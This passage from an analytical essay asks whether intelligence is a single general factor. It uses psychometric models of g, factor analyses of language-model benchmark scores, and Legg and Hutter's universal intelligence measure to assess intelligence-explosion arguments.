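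Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s that the tests could correlate without any general ability. Suppose the mind has many small, unrelated abilities, and every test draws on some of them. If two tests each use 100 abilities of equal importance and have 50 in common, their scores will correlate at 0.5, because half of what they measure is the same.

Shalizi ran a version of this on a computer. Each of 11 imaginary tests drew a random selection from a pool of 500 abilities and added some that no other test used, which made 2,766 abilities in all. He gave 1,000 imaginary people a random level of each ability, added up their scores and ran a standard factor analysis. A single factor accounted for 47.8% of the differences, although only three of the abilities played a part in all 11 tests. A standard statistical check found nothing wrong with the hypothesis that one factor explained all the correlations.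 (This first run came out on the high side. Over a thousand repetitions the average was 29%.)

This works because of how random selections overlap. If one test uses 80% of the pool and another uses 50%, they share about 40% of it (0.8 × 0.5). Overlaps multiply just as Spearman's loadings do, so the correlations look as if they came from a single factor. In his later notes, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi says that correlations alone can't distinguish the two theories. He doesn't believe that minds contain thousands of equal and independent abilities, and he admits that Thomson's model produces too strong a g. The model's scores easily pass the check for a single factor, which real intelligence tests fail.

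Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in 2006. In their model, abilities start out unrelated but help one another to grow. A child with a good vocabulary learns more from a maths lesson, and the maths then makes some new words easier to learn. Imagine two abilities, each of which would reach its own limit if it developed alone, and let each also gain 30% of the other's level. The levels are then

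x₁ = K₁ + 0.3x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.3x₁,

where K₁ and K₂ are the separate limits. Even if the limits are uncorrelated from person to person and equally variable, the final levels have a correlation of 0.6/1.09, or about 0.55. A researcher who tested only adults would find a general factor that wasn't there when the abilities started to develop. The model also contains a feedback loop of the kind that Chalmers allows when he lets G and H amplify each other, but this one settles down. If both limits are 100, both abilities stop at about 143.

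Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is closer to Thomson's, except that some processes matter much more than others. Nearly every test uses attention and working memory, while other processes handle only particular material, such as words or shapes. Strength in one process can't fully make up for weakness in another, so someone who loses track of a question halfway through will probably get it wrong, however many words they know. In this theory g is an index, like the cost of living, and doesn't cause anything. Shalizi's earlier essay offers some support for the emphasis on memory. He says that if g correlates with anything in cognitive psychology, it is working memory capacity.

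### What would happen if one ability improved?

Which explanation is right matters little for predicting exam results but a great deal for a takeoff argument, because the argument is that H will rise *when* G rises. We can't tell from a correlation among people who already differ what would happen if somebody changed one of them.

If there is a common cause, increasing it improves everything together. In the invented example, an increase of one standard deviation raises vocabulary by 0.9 standard deviations and digit memory by 0.6. Shalizi's simulation has no common cause. Raising one ability by one standard deviation adds less than a twentieth of a standard deviation to the score on a test that uses 506 abilities, including that one, and adds nothing to a test that doesn't use it. Mutualism is in between. If the first ability's limit goes up by 10 points, that ability ends up about 11 points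 higher and the other about 3 points higher. Under process overlap theory, better working memory would help with almost everything, but a better vocabulary would help mainly with verbal tasks.

In at least one well-known case, a person's score on one task rose enormously without the gain carrying over to other tasks. In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues reported on a student who practised memorising strings of digits for over 230 hours. He went from 7 digits to 79, partly by learning to treat them as running times. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could remember about six. Digit memory correlates with other mental tests across people, but that correlation did not predict the effect of his training.

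So even a very strong g would not by itself support Chalmers' tracking premise. We would need to know that an AI system's other abilities also depend on whatever makes it better at programming.

### Is g a statistical artefact?

Shalizi's essay also makes the stronger claim that g is a myth. He means that finding a general factor tells you almost nothing new once you know that the tests correlate positively, not that psychologists have miscalculated.

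As a matter of algebra, whenever every variable in a set correlates positively with every other, factor analysis will produce a leading factor on which they all load positively, whatever the variables measure. Shalizi applied a similar technique to ten features of different car models and got a leading factor that amounted to size, which rose with price, weight and horsepower and fell with gas mileage. Finding such a factor does not by itself show that a single hidden property causes the correlations.

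He then asked how large a share of the differences a meaningless factor could account for. He filled in correlation tables for five imaginary tests with random positive numbers. On average, one factor accounted for 47% of the differences, more than the figure of around a third that he considers typical of real intelligence tests. In one set the factor accounted for 55.9%, but one test had a low loading. When he dropped that test, as someone designing an intelligence test might, the share rose to 67.9%. He thinks something similar has happened in psychology, where test makers accept a new test if it correlates with the old ones and then point to the correlations as evidence for g.

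*Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a reply by the pseudonymous blogger Dalliard, disputes this last step. If the correlations came from the way people choose tests, a test maker who ignored g and tried to measure several independent abilities should find many zero or negative correlations. According to Dalliard, some of the most eminent psychometricians spent their careers looking for exceptions to the positive manifold and found none.

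I doubt that the selection of tests is the whole explanation, since Shalizi himself says that almost any set of mental tests will show positive correlations.

 

Dalliard's reply does not refute Shalizi's main point, though, which is that the correlations between mental tests don't show that they have a single cause. Dalliard concludes that the tests correlate because they all share "one or more sources of variance", and Thomson's overlapping abilities are shared sources of variance too. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *g a statistical myth* thought that the two writers were talking past each other, which seems right, since Dalliard is defending the correlations themselves.

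Shalizi also accepts that his argument doesn't rule out a single variable behind most human mental performance. He compares factor analysis to a stopped watch that reads 12 o'clock. Pointing out that the watch has stopped doesn't show that it isn't noon. But he thinks the evidence from brain science and cognitive psychology is against such a variable.

### What the analogy does show

Even so, g can be useful. Shalizi accepts, for the sake of argument, that IQ helps to predict college grades, salaries and arrests, though less well than many people claim. He adds that a score combining IQ with physical fitness and good looks would probably predict success in life even better, but that it would be silly to treat that score as a cause. His joke supports the modest version of the analogy, which is that a number can predict things even when nobody knows what it measures, or when it measures a mixture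 of different things.

That is enough to answer a critic who says that talk of intelligence is meaningless until someone defines it. The LessWrong post *The Futility of Intelligence* makes this kind of complaint. It suggests replacing "intelligence" with "magic" in sentences about what a superhuman AI will do, and argues that they convey exactly as much as before. A commenter replied that "the cheetah will win the race, because it is very fast" is a real explanation even though it doesn't mention muscles. It rules out a head start, for example. Similarly, saying that a general won because he was intelligent rules out luck and superior numbers.

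People with a high g do well at many things, which makes g a precedent for the link between G and H. But g isn't a model for the other half of Chalmers' argument, that the capacity feeds back on itself. Nothing in the evidence for g suggests that it does this, and a person who scores 130 can't use the extra points to make someone who scores 140.

### Differences between people

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller complains that writers on AI confuse two things that psychologists call intelligence. One is the mental abilities that practically all people share, such as learning a language or planning a journey. The other is the differences between people in how well they do such things. IQ and g concern these differences. Miller says that anyone who thinks psychologists have discovered a distinct faculty called general intelligence inside each person seriously misunderstands the last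 120 years of research.

The way psychologists calculate g shows why he is right. Correlations depend only on where each person stands relative to the others. If everyone's scores on every test doubled, all the correlations and loadings would stay the same. If everyone had exactly Einstein's abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and therefore no g, even though everyone would be very able. A takeoff is a rise in the level of ability, which this calculation doesn't measure.

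Some defenders of takeoff arguments accept this and don't rely on g. Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the situation to designing the first aeroplane. The designer should ask how birds stay up at all, and has little use for a "Fly-Q" that ranks pigeons. He thinks the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is much better evidence, because humans both prove difficult theorems and land probes on Mars, though evolution prepared them for neither. This comparison at least concerns the level of ability, which is the relevant question. But only one species has done any of this, and it differs from chimpanzees in many ways at once, including language and the ability to build on what earlier generations learned. It is hard to say which of these differences an AI developer would have to reproduce, or whether increasing them further would have a similar effect again.

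### An IQ of 6,455

IQ ranks people against other people, so the scale ends at the highest-ranking person. If scores follow the usual bell curve, that person, out of eight billion, should have an IQ of about 195. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that we somehow establish that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455. That would put it 424 standard deviations above the human average, where there is nobody to compare it with.

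Bostrom himself objects that we would have no idea what such an AI could do. An IQ of 130 is informative because psychologists have data on how people with that score do at school and at work, but they have no such data for 6,455. He points out that the AI might not even have the general intelligence of a normal adult, because it might just be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms for answering test questions. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, likewise warns against inferring broad abilities from an AI's success on an IQ test. Another commenter on *The Futility of Intelligence* noted that even for people, most of the evidence comes from the middle of the range, so it doesn't tell us much about the top.

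Bostrom therefore drops the single score and lists six strategically important tasks, including hacking, persuasion, technological research and improving AI. He then asks whether a system excels at each. This is much closer to Chalmers' approach of naming particular capacities than to g.

### Alexander and his critics

The argument over whether any of this applies to machines peaked in July 2023, when Alexander answered a tweet that tied intelligence explosion arguments to Platonism, roughly the belief that intelligence exists as a pure essence. He replied that the arguments only require intelligence to exist in the same fuzzy way as strength. His main human example is the SAT, the American college admission test, on which verbal and maths scores correlate at 0.72. The grip strengths of a person's two hands correlate at 0.76, and nobody thinks "strong grip" is a meaningless phrase.

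Alexander then extended the point to AI, noting that GPT-4 did better than GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT. He attributed this to what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the bitter lesson, that adding computing power and training data has worked better than building in clever ideas about language or vision. If the same enormous network learns everything, enlarging it should improve everything, at least roughly.

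He imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can become even stronger. He says this shows only that an explosion is a coherent idea. The box gives a single boost, so an explosion would need a long series of boxes, each holding enough steroids to make someone strong enough to open the next.

The LessWrong reply *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq* accepts that IQ is useful for people and compares it to a "football quotient" that combines skills such as dribbling and shooting. Two players with the same quotient can have quite different skills, but it would still be a decent guide to who is good at football. The test works less well on machines. The author guesses that GPT-4 would score in the top 1% on a written football test, but it couldn't take part in the practical at all. It also had no long-term memory, so it might pass the bar exam and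 still be unable to represent a client from one meeting to the next. The author attributes the human g largely to nearly everyone having the same basic equipment, including sight, memory, language and control of their limbs. AI systems can lack any of these, and the author thinks it makes no sense to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car.

Newer models can process images and use tools, so some of these examples are out of date. The argument about architecture is still relevant, because it concerns whether inferences we make about people also apply to programs. If a stranger writes well, we can guess that they can also find their way to the station, because they have a human brain. We have much weaker grounds for guessing the same about a program that writes well.

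A commenter on the reply agreed that AI systems have no g, with what he called the huge caveat that the raw amount of computation might play the same role. He also questioned the explanation of g in people. He attributed g to the design of neurons, which is basically the same throughout each brain but varies a little from person to person, so a better design helps with everything. If most progress in AI comes from more data and computing power, these could similarly raise many abilities at once. He added that the argument still works, though it is slightly weaker, if intelligence is a bundle of capacities instead of a single quantity.

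His suggestion is more useful to defenders of the takeoff argument than the analogy with g, because developers can deliberately increase computing power and see what improves. It also offers a way for one narrow skill to improve the others. An AI that designed better chips would make more computing power available, and developers could use it to train systems that were better at many things, even if skill at chip design had not previously correlated with those other abilities. Whether this would work depends on how many abilities improve with extra computing power, which researchers can study by giving many different models the same tests.

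## Do AI systems show a general factor?

Several groups of researchers have run many AI models on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and calculated how the scores correlate. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, factor analysis will extract a general factor, much as psychologists use it to extract g from people's test scores. The correlations have been mostly positive and often very high, but their cause is less clear.

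### One factor or three?

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. A standard rule for choosing the number of factors gave three, which correspond roughly to comprehension, reasoning, and predicting the next word of a text. They accounted for 33%, 17% and 31% of the differences between models, respectively.

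These three factors were correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning but only 0.22 for reasoning and word prediction. One could presumably put a general factor above them, as psychologists do with g. But 29 models are very few for an analysis of 27 tasks, and the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge. Also, 21 of the models came from three companies (OpenAI, Cohere and AI21), so the sample was less varied than its size suggests.

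Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. According to Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and had 591 after removing the redundant ones. They expected to find separate factors for abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get a statistical model of that kind to fit. The one that fit had a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, and a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. Ilić and Gignac were cautious about calling this intelligence. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*,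 they thought "achievement" was a better description because the benchmarks mostly test what a model has already learned.

The general factor also appears in more recent models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the differences in scores, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The paper treats this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

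They then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. Psychologists regard it as a classic measure of fluid intelligence. When the models had to read the patterns from images, their scores correlated at only 0.09 with their average on ordinary benchmarks. Ten models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, since a 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.6 to 0.7. But the models did much better on text than on images in all three tests, so a high average on mostly text-based benchmarks may be weak evidence of what they can do with pictures.

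### How size alone can produce a general factor

Large models generally do better than small ones at almost everything. This is enough to produce a very strong general factor even if the skills have no other connection.

Suppose there are twelve models in three sizes, and each takes a translation test and an arithmetic test.

| Size | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25 and 25 | 25 and 35 | 35 and 25 | 35 and 35 |
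| Medium | 45 and 45 | 45 and 55 | 55 and 45 | 55 and 55 |
| Large | 65 and 65 | 65 and 75 | 75 and 65 | 75 and 75 |

The first number in each cell is the translation score, and the second is the arithmetic score. Among models of the same size, a model's translation score doesn't help predict its arithmetic score, because the correlation within each row is exactly 0. Over all twelve models the correlation is 0.91, because size moves both scores together.

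With more tests of this kind, one would also get an impressive factor. If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, accounts for

(1 + (K − 1)r)/K

of the differences. For four tests that correlate at 0.91, this is about 93%. (The formula also shows why one shouldn't compare such percentages too closely. A correlation of 0.5 gives 60% with five tests but only about 52% with twenty, and five completely unrelated tests would still give 20%.)

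Release date has the same effect. Developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, so newer models are better at nearly everything. This alone will produce a positive manifold in a sample that spans several years.

Near-copies make the evidence look stronger than it is. Anyone can download an open model, train it a little further and submit the result to a leaderboard under a new name. Suppose a leaderboard contains a hundred slight variations on one good model and a hundred on one bad model. Nearly every pair of tests will then correlate at close to 1, and the sample size will appear to be 200, but there are only two independent observations. For this reason, it was sensible of Ilić and Gignac to discard about 85% of their models. Kearns kept nearly every model on a later version of the same leaderboard, for a total of 4,395.

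The benchmarks aren't independent of one another. Several test school or competition mathematics, and many use the same multiple-choice format. Their questions can also leak into models' training data. If the answers to five popular benchmarks are in that data, the model's scores on all five go up, which looks the same in a factor analysis as an improvement in general ability. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, adds that few benchmarks come with a clear account of what they measure. Psychologists usually begin designing a test by defining the ability they want to measure, whereas benchmark developers tend to collect many questions on a theme. So two benchmarks with different names may measure much the same mixture of things.

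### What remains when size is held constant

If the toy example described the real situation, the correlations would vanish among models of equal size. Kearns checked this on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that covers tasks such as logic puzzles, detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. For each set, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, and the usual measure of size), then looked at how far each model's actual score was above or below the curve.

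The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The first factor's eigenvalue, a common measure of its strength, fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. So size explains some of the positive manifold, but most of it remains.

This makes it surprising that Kearns concludes the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. Kearns bases this on a comparison of two statistical analyses. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of what the tests had in common. In Kearns' preferred analysis, which includes each AI model's size, the largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Taking account of size seems to have broken up the general factor.

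But the preferred analysis also converts the percentage scores to a scale that stretches out differences near the top and bottom. When Kearns made this conversion and left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. So it was the change of scale that broke up the dominant factor. Size also explained only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor (and 25% in Ilić and Gignac's study), so much of the factor must come from something else.

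In another experiment in the thesis, Kearns set aside one of the 19 sets of questions at a time and used the other models to predict how the best-scoring fifth of models would do on it. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56. Predictions from the models' scores on the other 18 sets had an error of 1.16 or 1.47, depending on the method. If the factor only measured size, the other scores shouldn't have helped nearly so much.

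Krakauer did a similar check for release date. He collected published scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five of his main benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions). The first component accounted for 90% of the differences in scores. After he removed the part of each score that release date predicts, it still accounted for 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks remained positive.

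I give these two results more weight than the headline percentages, though neither shows that models have a general ability in any deep sense. Parameter count is a crude measure of what goes into a model. A small model trained on a huge amount of good text can easily beat a larger one that wasn't, and neither Kearns nor Krakauer controls for training compute, the total calculation used in training. Leaked questions could also explain some of the remaining correlation.

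If size or compute does explain the general factor, that fits the LessWrong commenter's suggestion that raw computation plays the role of g in AI systems. But it would support only a narrow claim about takeoff. We could expect an AI that obtains more compute to improve broadly, but we couldn't infer the same about an AI that finds a better way to write code.

### Is the general factor getting weaker?

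The "fall" in the title of Krakauer's paper means that the first component accounted for a smaller share of the differences between models over time, while the models' scores kept rising. He grouped the models by release date and repeated the analysis within each group, with and without GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | – |
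| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 64% (4 models) | – |

His explanation is that developers first trained larger versions of the same kind of network on more data, then began to use different designs. Some built networks in which only a part is active at a time, some trained models to reason at length before answering, and others specialised in code. If this were right, it would mean that abilities become less correlated across systems as their designs diverge.

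The small sample sizes, shown in brackets, are a serious problem, though. For the two middle periods, Krakauer reports average correlations among four benchmarks of 0.90 (eight models) and 0.73 (seven models). If each figure were the correlation between just two benchmarks, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the true value would run from about 0.53 to 0.98 for the first and from slightly below 0 to 0.96 for the second. An average over six pairs is steadier than a single correlation, but all six pairs come from the same few models.

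The last row is weaker still, as Krakauer accepts. He suggests that a second factor appeared with the reasoning models, and gives it an eigenvalue of 1.88. With four benchmarks the eigenvalues must add up to 4, so this factor would account for 47% of the total, and the two components together for an impossible 111%. The same error inflates the other rows of his table by smaller amounts. Correcting it reduces the second component to about 35%, which is still large, but four models are too few to establish a second factor. In every analysis with enough data for a test, he found one factor stronger than chance would produce and no second one.

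Those tests also don't address the question in the title. They show a general factor in both of the middle periods, but not that the difference between 92% and 77% is larger than expected by chance. He did test for a change over time by adding models one by one and recalculating the first component, and the result was significant. But each step reuses all the earlier models, and he warns that the test mixes up a trend over time with a change in structure. In that series, the first component on four benchmarks never dropped below 90%.

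Even if the fall is real, it might only reflect a narrower spread of general ability among the models. If nine-tenths of the variation in each score comes from general ability and one-tenth from quirks of the particular test, the tests will correlate at 0.90. If the next group of models is half as spread out in general ability, and the variation from quirks stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.69. On four benchmarks, the first component's share then falls from 92.5% to 77%, although the relationship between abilities hasn't changed. Something like this may well have happened, since the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two middle periods, which left less room for models to differ.

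Krakauer argues that the fall reflects a real divergence, because he also gets 77% for all 19 models after removing the effect of release date. But removing that effect also narrows the spread in general ability, so both results could be due to a narrower spread rather than a real divergence.

### Code, knowledge and some arithmetic

Krakauer also reports a correlation of just 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. If coding ability really were unrelated to hard general knowledge, that would be a good example of what Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle, with programming as G and knowledge as H.

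The paper is a bit unclear about which set of benchmarks the figure of 0.04 comes from. It reports 28 correlations, all positive, for six benchmarks in one sentence, but 15 for the same six elsewhere. Six benchmarks make 15 pairs (6 × 5/2) and eight make 28 (8 × 7/2), so there must be two sets. The set of eight excludes MMLU-Pro and has correlations between 0.42 and 0.96. The 0.04 comes from the set of six.

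Only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks. If the 0.04 correlation was computed from those nine, its confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be fairly strong. HumanEval was also becoming too easy by the time MMLU-Pro came out, and a test on which most models score near the maximum can't correlate strongly with anything.

Krakauer also subtracts the first component from the scores on his five main benchmarks. When he does, 7 of the 10 correlations between the remaining scores become negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence that models gain in one skill at the expense of another.

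Most of this follows from the arithmetic, however. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the first component, so subtracting it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. A model can't be above its own average on everything, so with five equally weighted and equally variable benchmarks, the leftover correlations must average −1/4, whatever the models are like. The correlations that remained positive are more informative. MATH still correlated with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K with HumanEval, which suggests that there are narrower abilities beneath the general one.

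### How capable and how general

Like g, the general factor of AI systems reflects only differences within a population, so it can be very strong even if no model is especially general. For example, if every model scores zero at folding laundry, that task drops out of the analysis.

José Hernández-Orallo, another of Burnell's co-authors, has proposed a way to describe one system at a time. In 2021 he and four colleagues sorted tasks by difficulty to separate how *capable* a system is from how *general* it is. Capability is roughly how much the system can do across the whole range of difficulty, and generality depends on how consistently it succeeds up to some level before it starts to fail.

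Suppose there are 100 tasks, ten at each of ten levels of difficulty. One system solves every task up to level five and none above it. Another solves half of the tasks at every level, perhaps because it is good at algebra and bad at geography. Both solve 50 tasks, so they are equally capable, but the first is much more general. You could rely on the first for any task at level four, but you would need to know a task's subject to predict whether the second could solve it.

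The result depends on how one measures difficulty. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for people and trivial for a calculator, so ranking tasks by how hard people find them may make a regular machine look erratic. But the measure applies to a single machine, so we could use it on the first AI of a completely new design, for which there is no population to analyse.

An average score can hide the same difference. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalise weak spots to varying degrees. A system that scores 90 each on reasoning, knowledge and language but 10 on long-term memory has an ordinary average of 70, a geometric mean of 52 and a harmonic mean of 30. The best summary depends on the job. If success requires every ability at once, as running a long research project might, the lowest figure is probably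 best.

Some writers measure how wide a system's range of skills is. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), an overview of such schemes, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to a classification that only distinguished "narrow" from "general", and proposed five grades, the highest for a system that can do every kind of human cognitive task.

These distinctions are useful for takeoff arguments because G could rise through capability alone. Successive machines might become more capable at designing chips and programs while their profiles became more uneven.

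### Would differently designed successors keep the pattern?

Nearly all the models in these studies are language models of the same basic type, trained on overlapping collections of internet text. Their developers also have similar goals. A company that sells a general assistant will notice if its new model has become worse at law or French, and will usually fix the problem before release. Some of the positive manifold may therefore reflect what customers want, and that part is little evidence of how abilities would correlate if developers didn't correct such weaknesses.

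More expensive family cars tend to be both faster and more comfortable, because buyers pay for both. But if engineers set out to build the fastest car they could, you wouldn't expect it to be more comfortable too.

Burnell and colleagues found a small case of this in AI. Developers often take a model that predicts text and train it further to follow instructions. In the study's sample, models with this extra training tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). Few people would mind, since hardly anyone needs a chatbot to predict text on a web page. But prediction got worse when developers trained for something else, even though the models had learned it first and it correlated positively with comprehension across the sample.

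An AI that designs its own successor might keep the usual methods and use more compute, in which case the existing correlations are a reasonable guide. It might also change the architecture, use different training data, or drop abilities that don't help with the next design. Chalmers' tracking may hold within the type of system that today's language models belong to, since the studies give some support to the idea that their abilities rise together. But the argument then works only if a takeoff happens within that type, and a machine far better than people at design seems quite likely to find a better type.

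## Would a formal definition of intelligence settle the matter?

Many definitions of intelligence already exist, and the AI researcher Shane Legg collected 71 of them. In a 2008 post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that the ones from dictionaries and psychologists were black boxes with human parts inside, but the AI researchers on Legg's list had tried to do better. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) still lists the difficulty of measuring intelligence among the arguments against an intelligence explosion.

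To be useful in a takeoff argument, a definition of intelligence has to let people score systems, at least roughly. It should rank systems in the same order whoever does the measuring, and it must allow scores far above the human level. Three well-known definitions each have trouble meeting at least one of these requirements.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

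Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, which takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A game of chess is one example. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could describe, provided that the total reward in it is limited.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
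- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so a 20-bit environment counts about 524,000 times less than a 1-bit one.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

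Under this definition Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which actions tended to bring rewards would score higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. That seems a reasonable result for a measure of *general* intelligence. Unlike IQ, Υ doesn't depend on how anyone else performs. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, and suggest that they might not do that well compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

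Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program in every case. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern to exploit, although no finite set of checks can look for every pattern. To estimate Υ, one could generate programs at random, treat each as an environment and measure how well the agent does. Legg and Veness worked on this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and they accept that turning the definition into a practical test isn't straightforward.

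Even a good estimate wouldn't be much use for spotting a takeoff. Suppose the shortest description of our world, including the task of designing a better computer chip, takes 1,000 bits. That environment's weight in the score is then about 1 in 10^301. If a machine went from hopeless to superb at chip design, its improvement in that environment would raise its score by too little for anyone to detect.

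### An upper limit on intelligence

The agent with the highest possible Υ is called AIXI. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, giving simpler ones more weight. It then works out all the possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but its score, which is below 1, is the highest any agent can get.

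This makes Υ a poor choice for Chalmers' G. If people scored 0.3, no machine could score more than about 3.3 times as much. Starting from the human score, a series of machines that each scored 10% higher than the last would have to stop after 12 generations.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asked whether the limit rules out an intelligence explosion. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy, so in a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, once a player had found that strategy, more computing power could not produce a smarter player. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by searching every possible game to the end would take far too much computing power, so chess programs can only get closer to it. The real world is much richer than chess, but if Υ is the right measure, machines there are also approaching a limit they can't pass. Hutter says that, at face value, this makes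 an intelligence explosion impossible.

He doesn't take this at face value, though. People might be so far below AIXI that the climb towards it would look like an explosion to us. Or a tiny advantage in Υ might decide which agents survive, as a split second can decide a race (an analogy he admits is weak). He doubts that people are already close to the maximum but can't rule it out. He also notes that the same approach to a limit would be a rise to infinity on a different scale.

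Hutter's second reason for doubt concerns speed. He imagines a society simulated on computers that keep getting faster. If its members and their surroundings speed up together, the members notice no change, but people watching from outside soon can't follow what is happening, and it may eventually look like random noise to them. If only the members speed up, they have more time to think between observations and should make better decisions, though there is presumably a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information. Chalmers separated speed from intelligence by stipulation, but Hutter finds the boundary hard to draw.

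### Changing the reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the *reference machine* that runs it. Computer scientists usually don't worry about this, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs for one machine into programs for another, so switching machines changes every K by at most a constant. But adding two bits to K cuts an environment's weight to a quarter.

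Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game and a maze. One agent, the Guesser, earns 0.9 in the game and 0.1 in the maze. Another agent, the Navigator, earns 0.1 in the game and 0.9 in the maze. On one reference machine the game takes 1 bit to describe and the maze takes 3, so their weights are ½ and ⅛. On another machine the lengths are swapped.

| Agent | Υ if the game takes 1 bit and the maze 3 | Υ if the maze takes 1 bit and the game 3 |
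|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 0.45 + 0.0125 = 0.4625 | 0.1125 + 0.05 = 0.1625 |
| Navigator | 0.05 + 0.1125 = 0.1625 | 0.0125 + 0.45 = 0.4625 |

The Guesser is nearly three times as intelligent as the Navigator on the first machine, and the reverse is true on the second, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that the choice of reference machine could change the order of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that it can be large. In one of their constructions, an agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where it gets the maximum reward for ever, or to "hell", where it gets nothing. They give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so every agent scores either more than 0.999 or less than 0.001,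 depending only on its first move. If AIXI's first move leads to hell, AIXI ranks among the least intelligent agents possible. (This has to be an AIXI built for a different reference machine, since AIXI always has the top score on its own.) They also prove that for any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some choice of weights puts it as close to the top score as you like. They conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective", although Hutter had described the same measure as unbiased and objective three years earlier.

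Such weights are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that the reference machines behind their results should count as unnatural. But excluding unnatural machines requires a rule for what is natural, and nobody has found a good one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. Allowing only machines that are easy to simulate on some standard machine raises the same problem, because one still has to choose the standard machine.

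Ranking agents by intelligence requires weights, and whoever chooses them decides which environments matter. Without weights, one agent would count as more intelligent than another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent meets this standard against any other, because for any way of behaving, some computable environment rewards it and punishes the alternatives.

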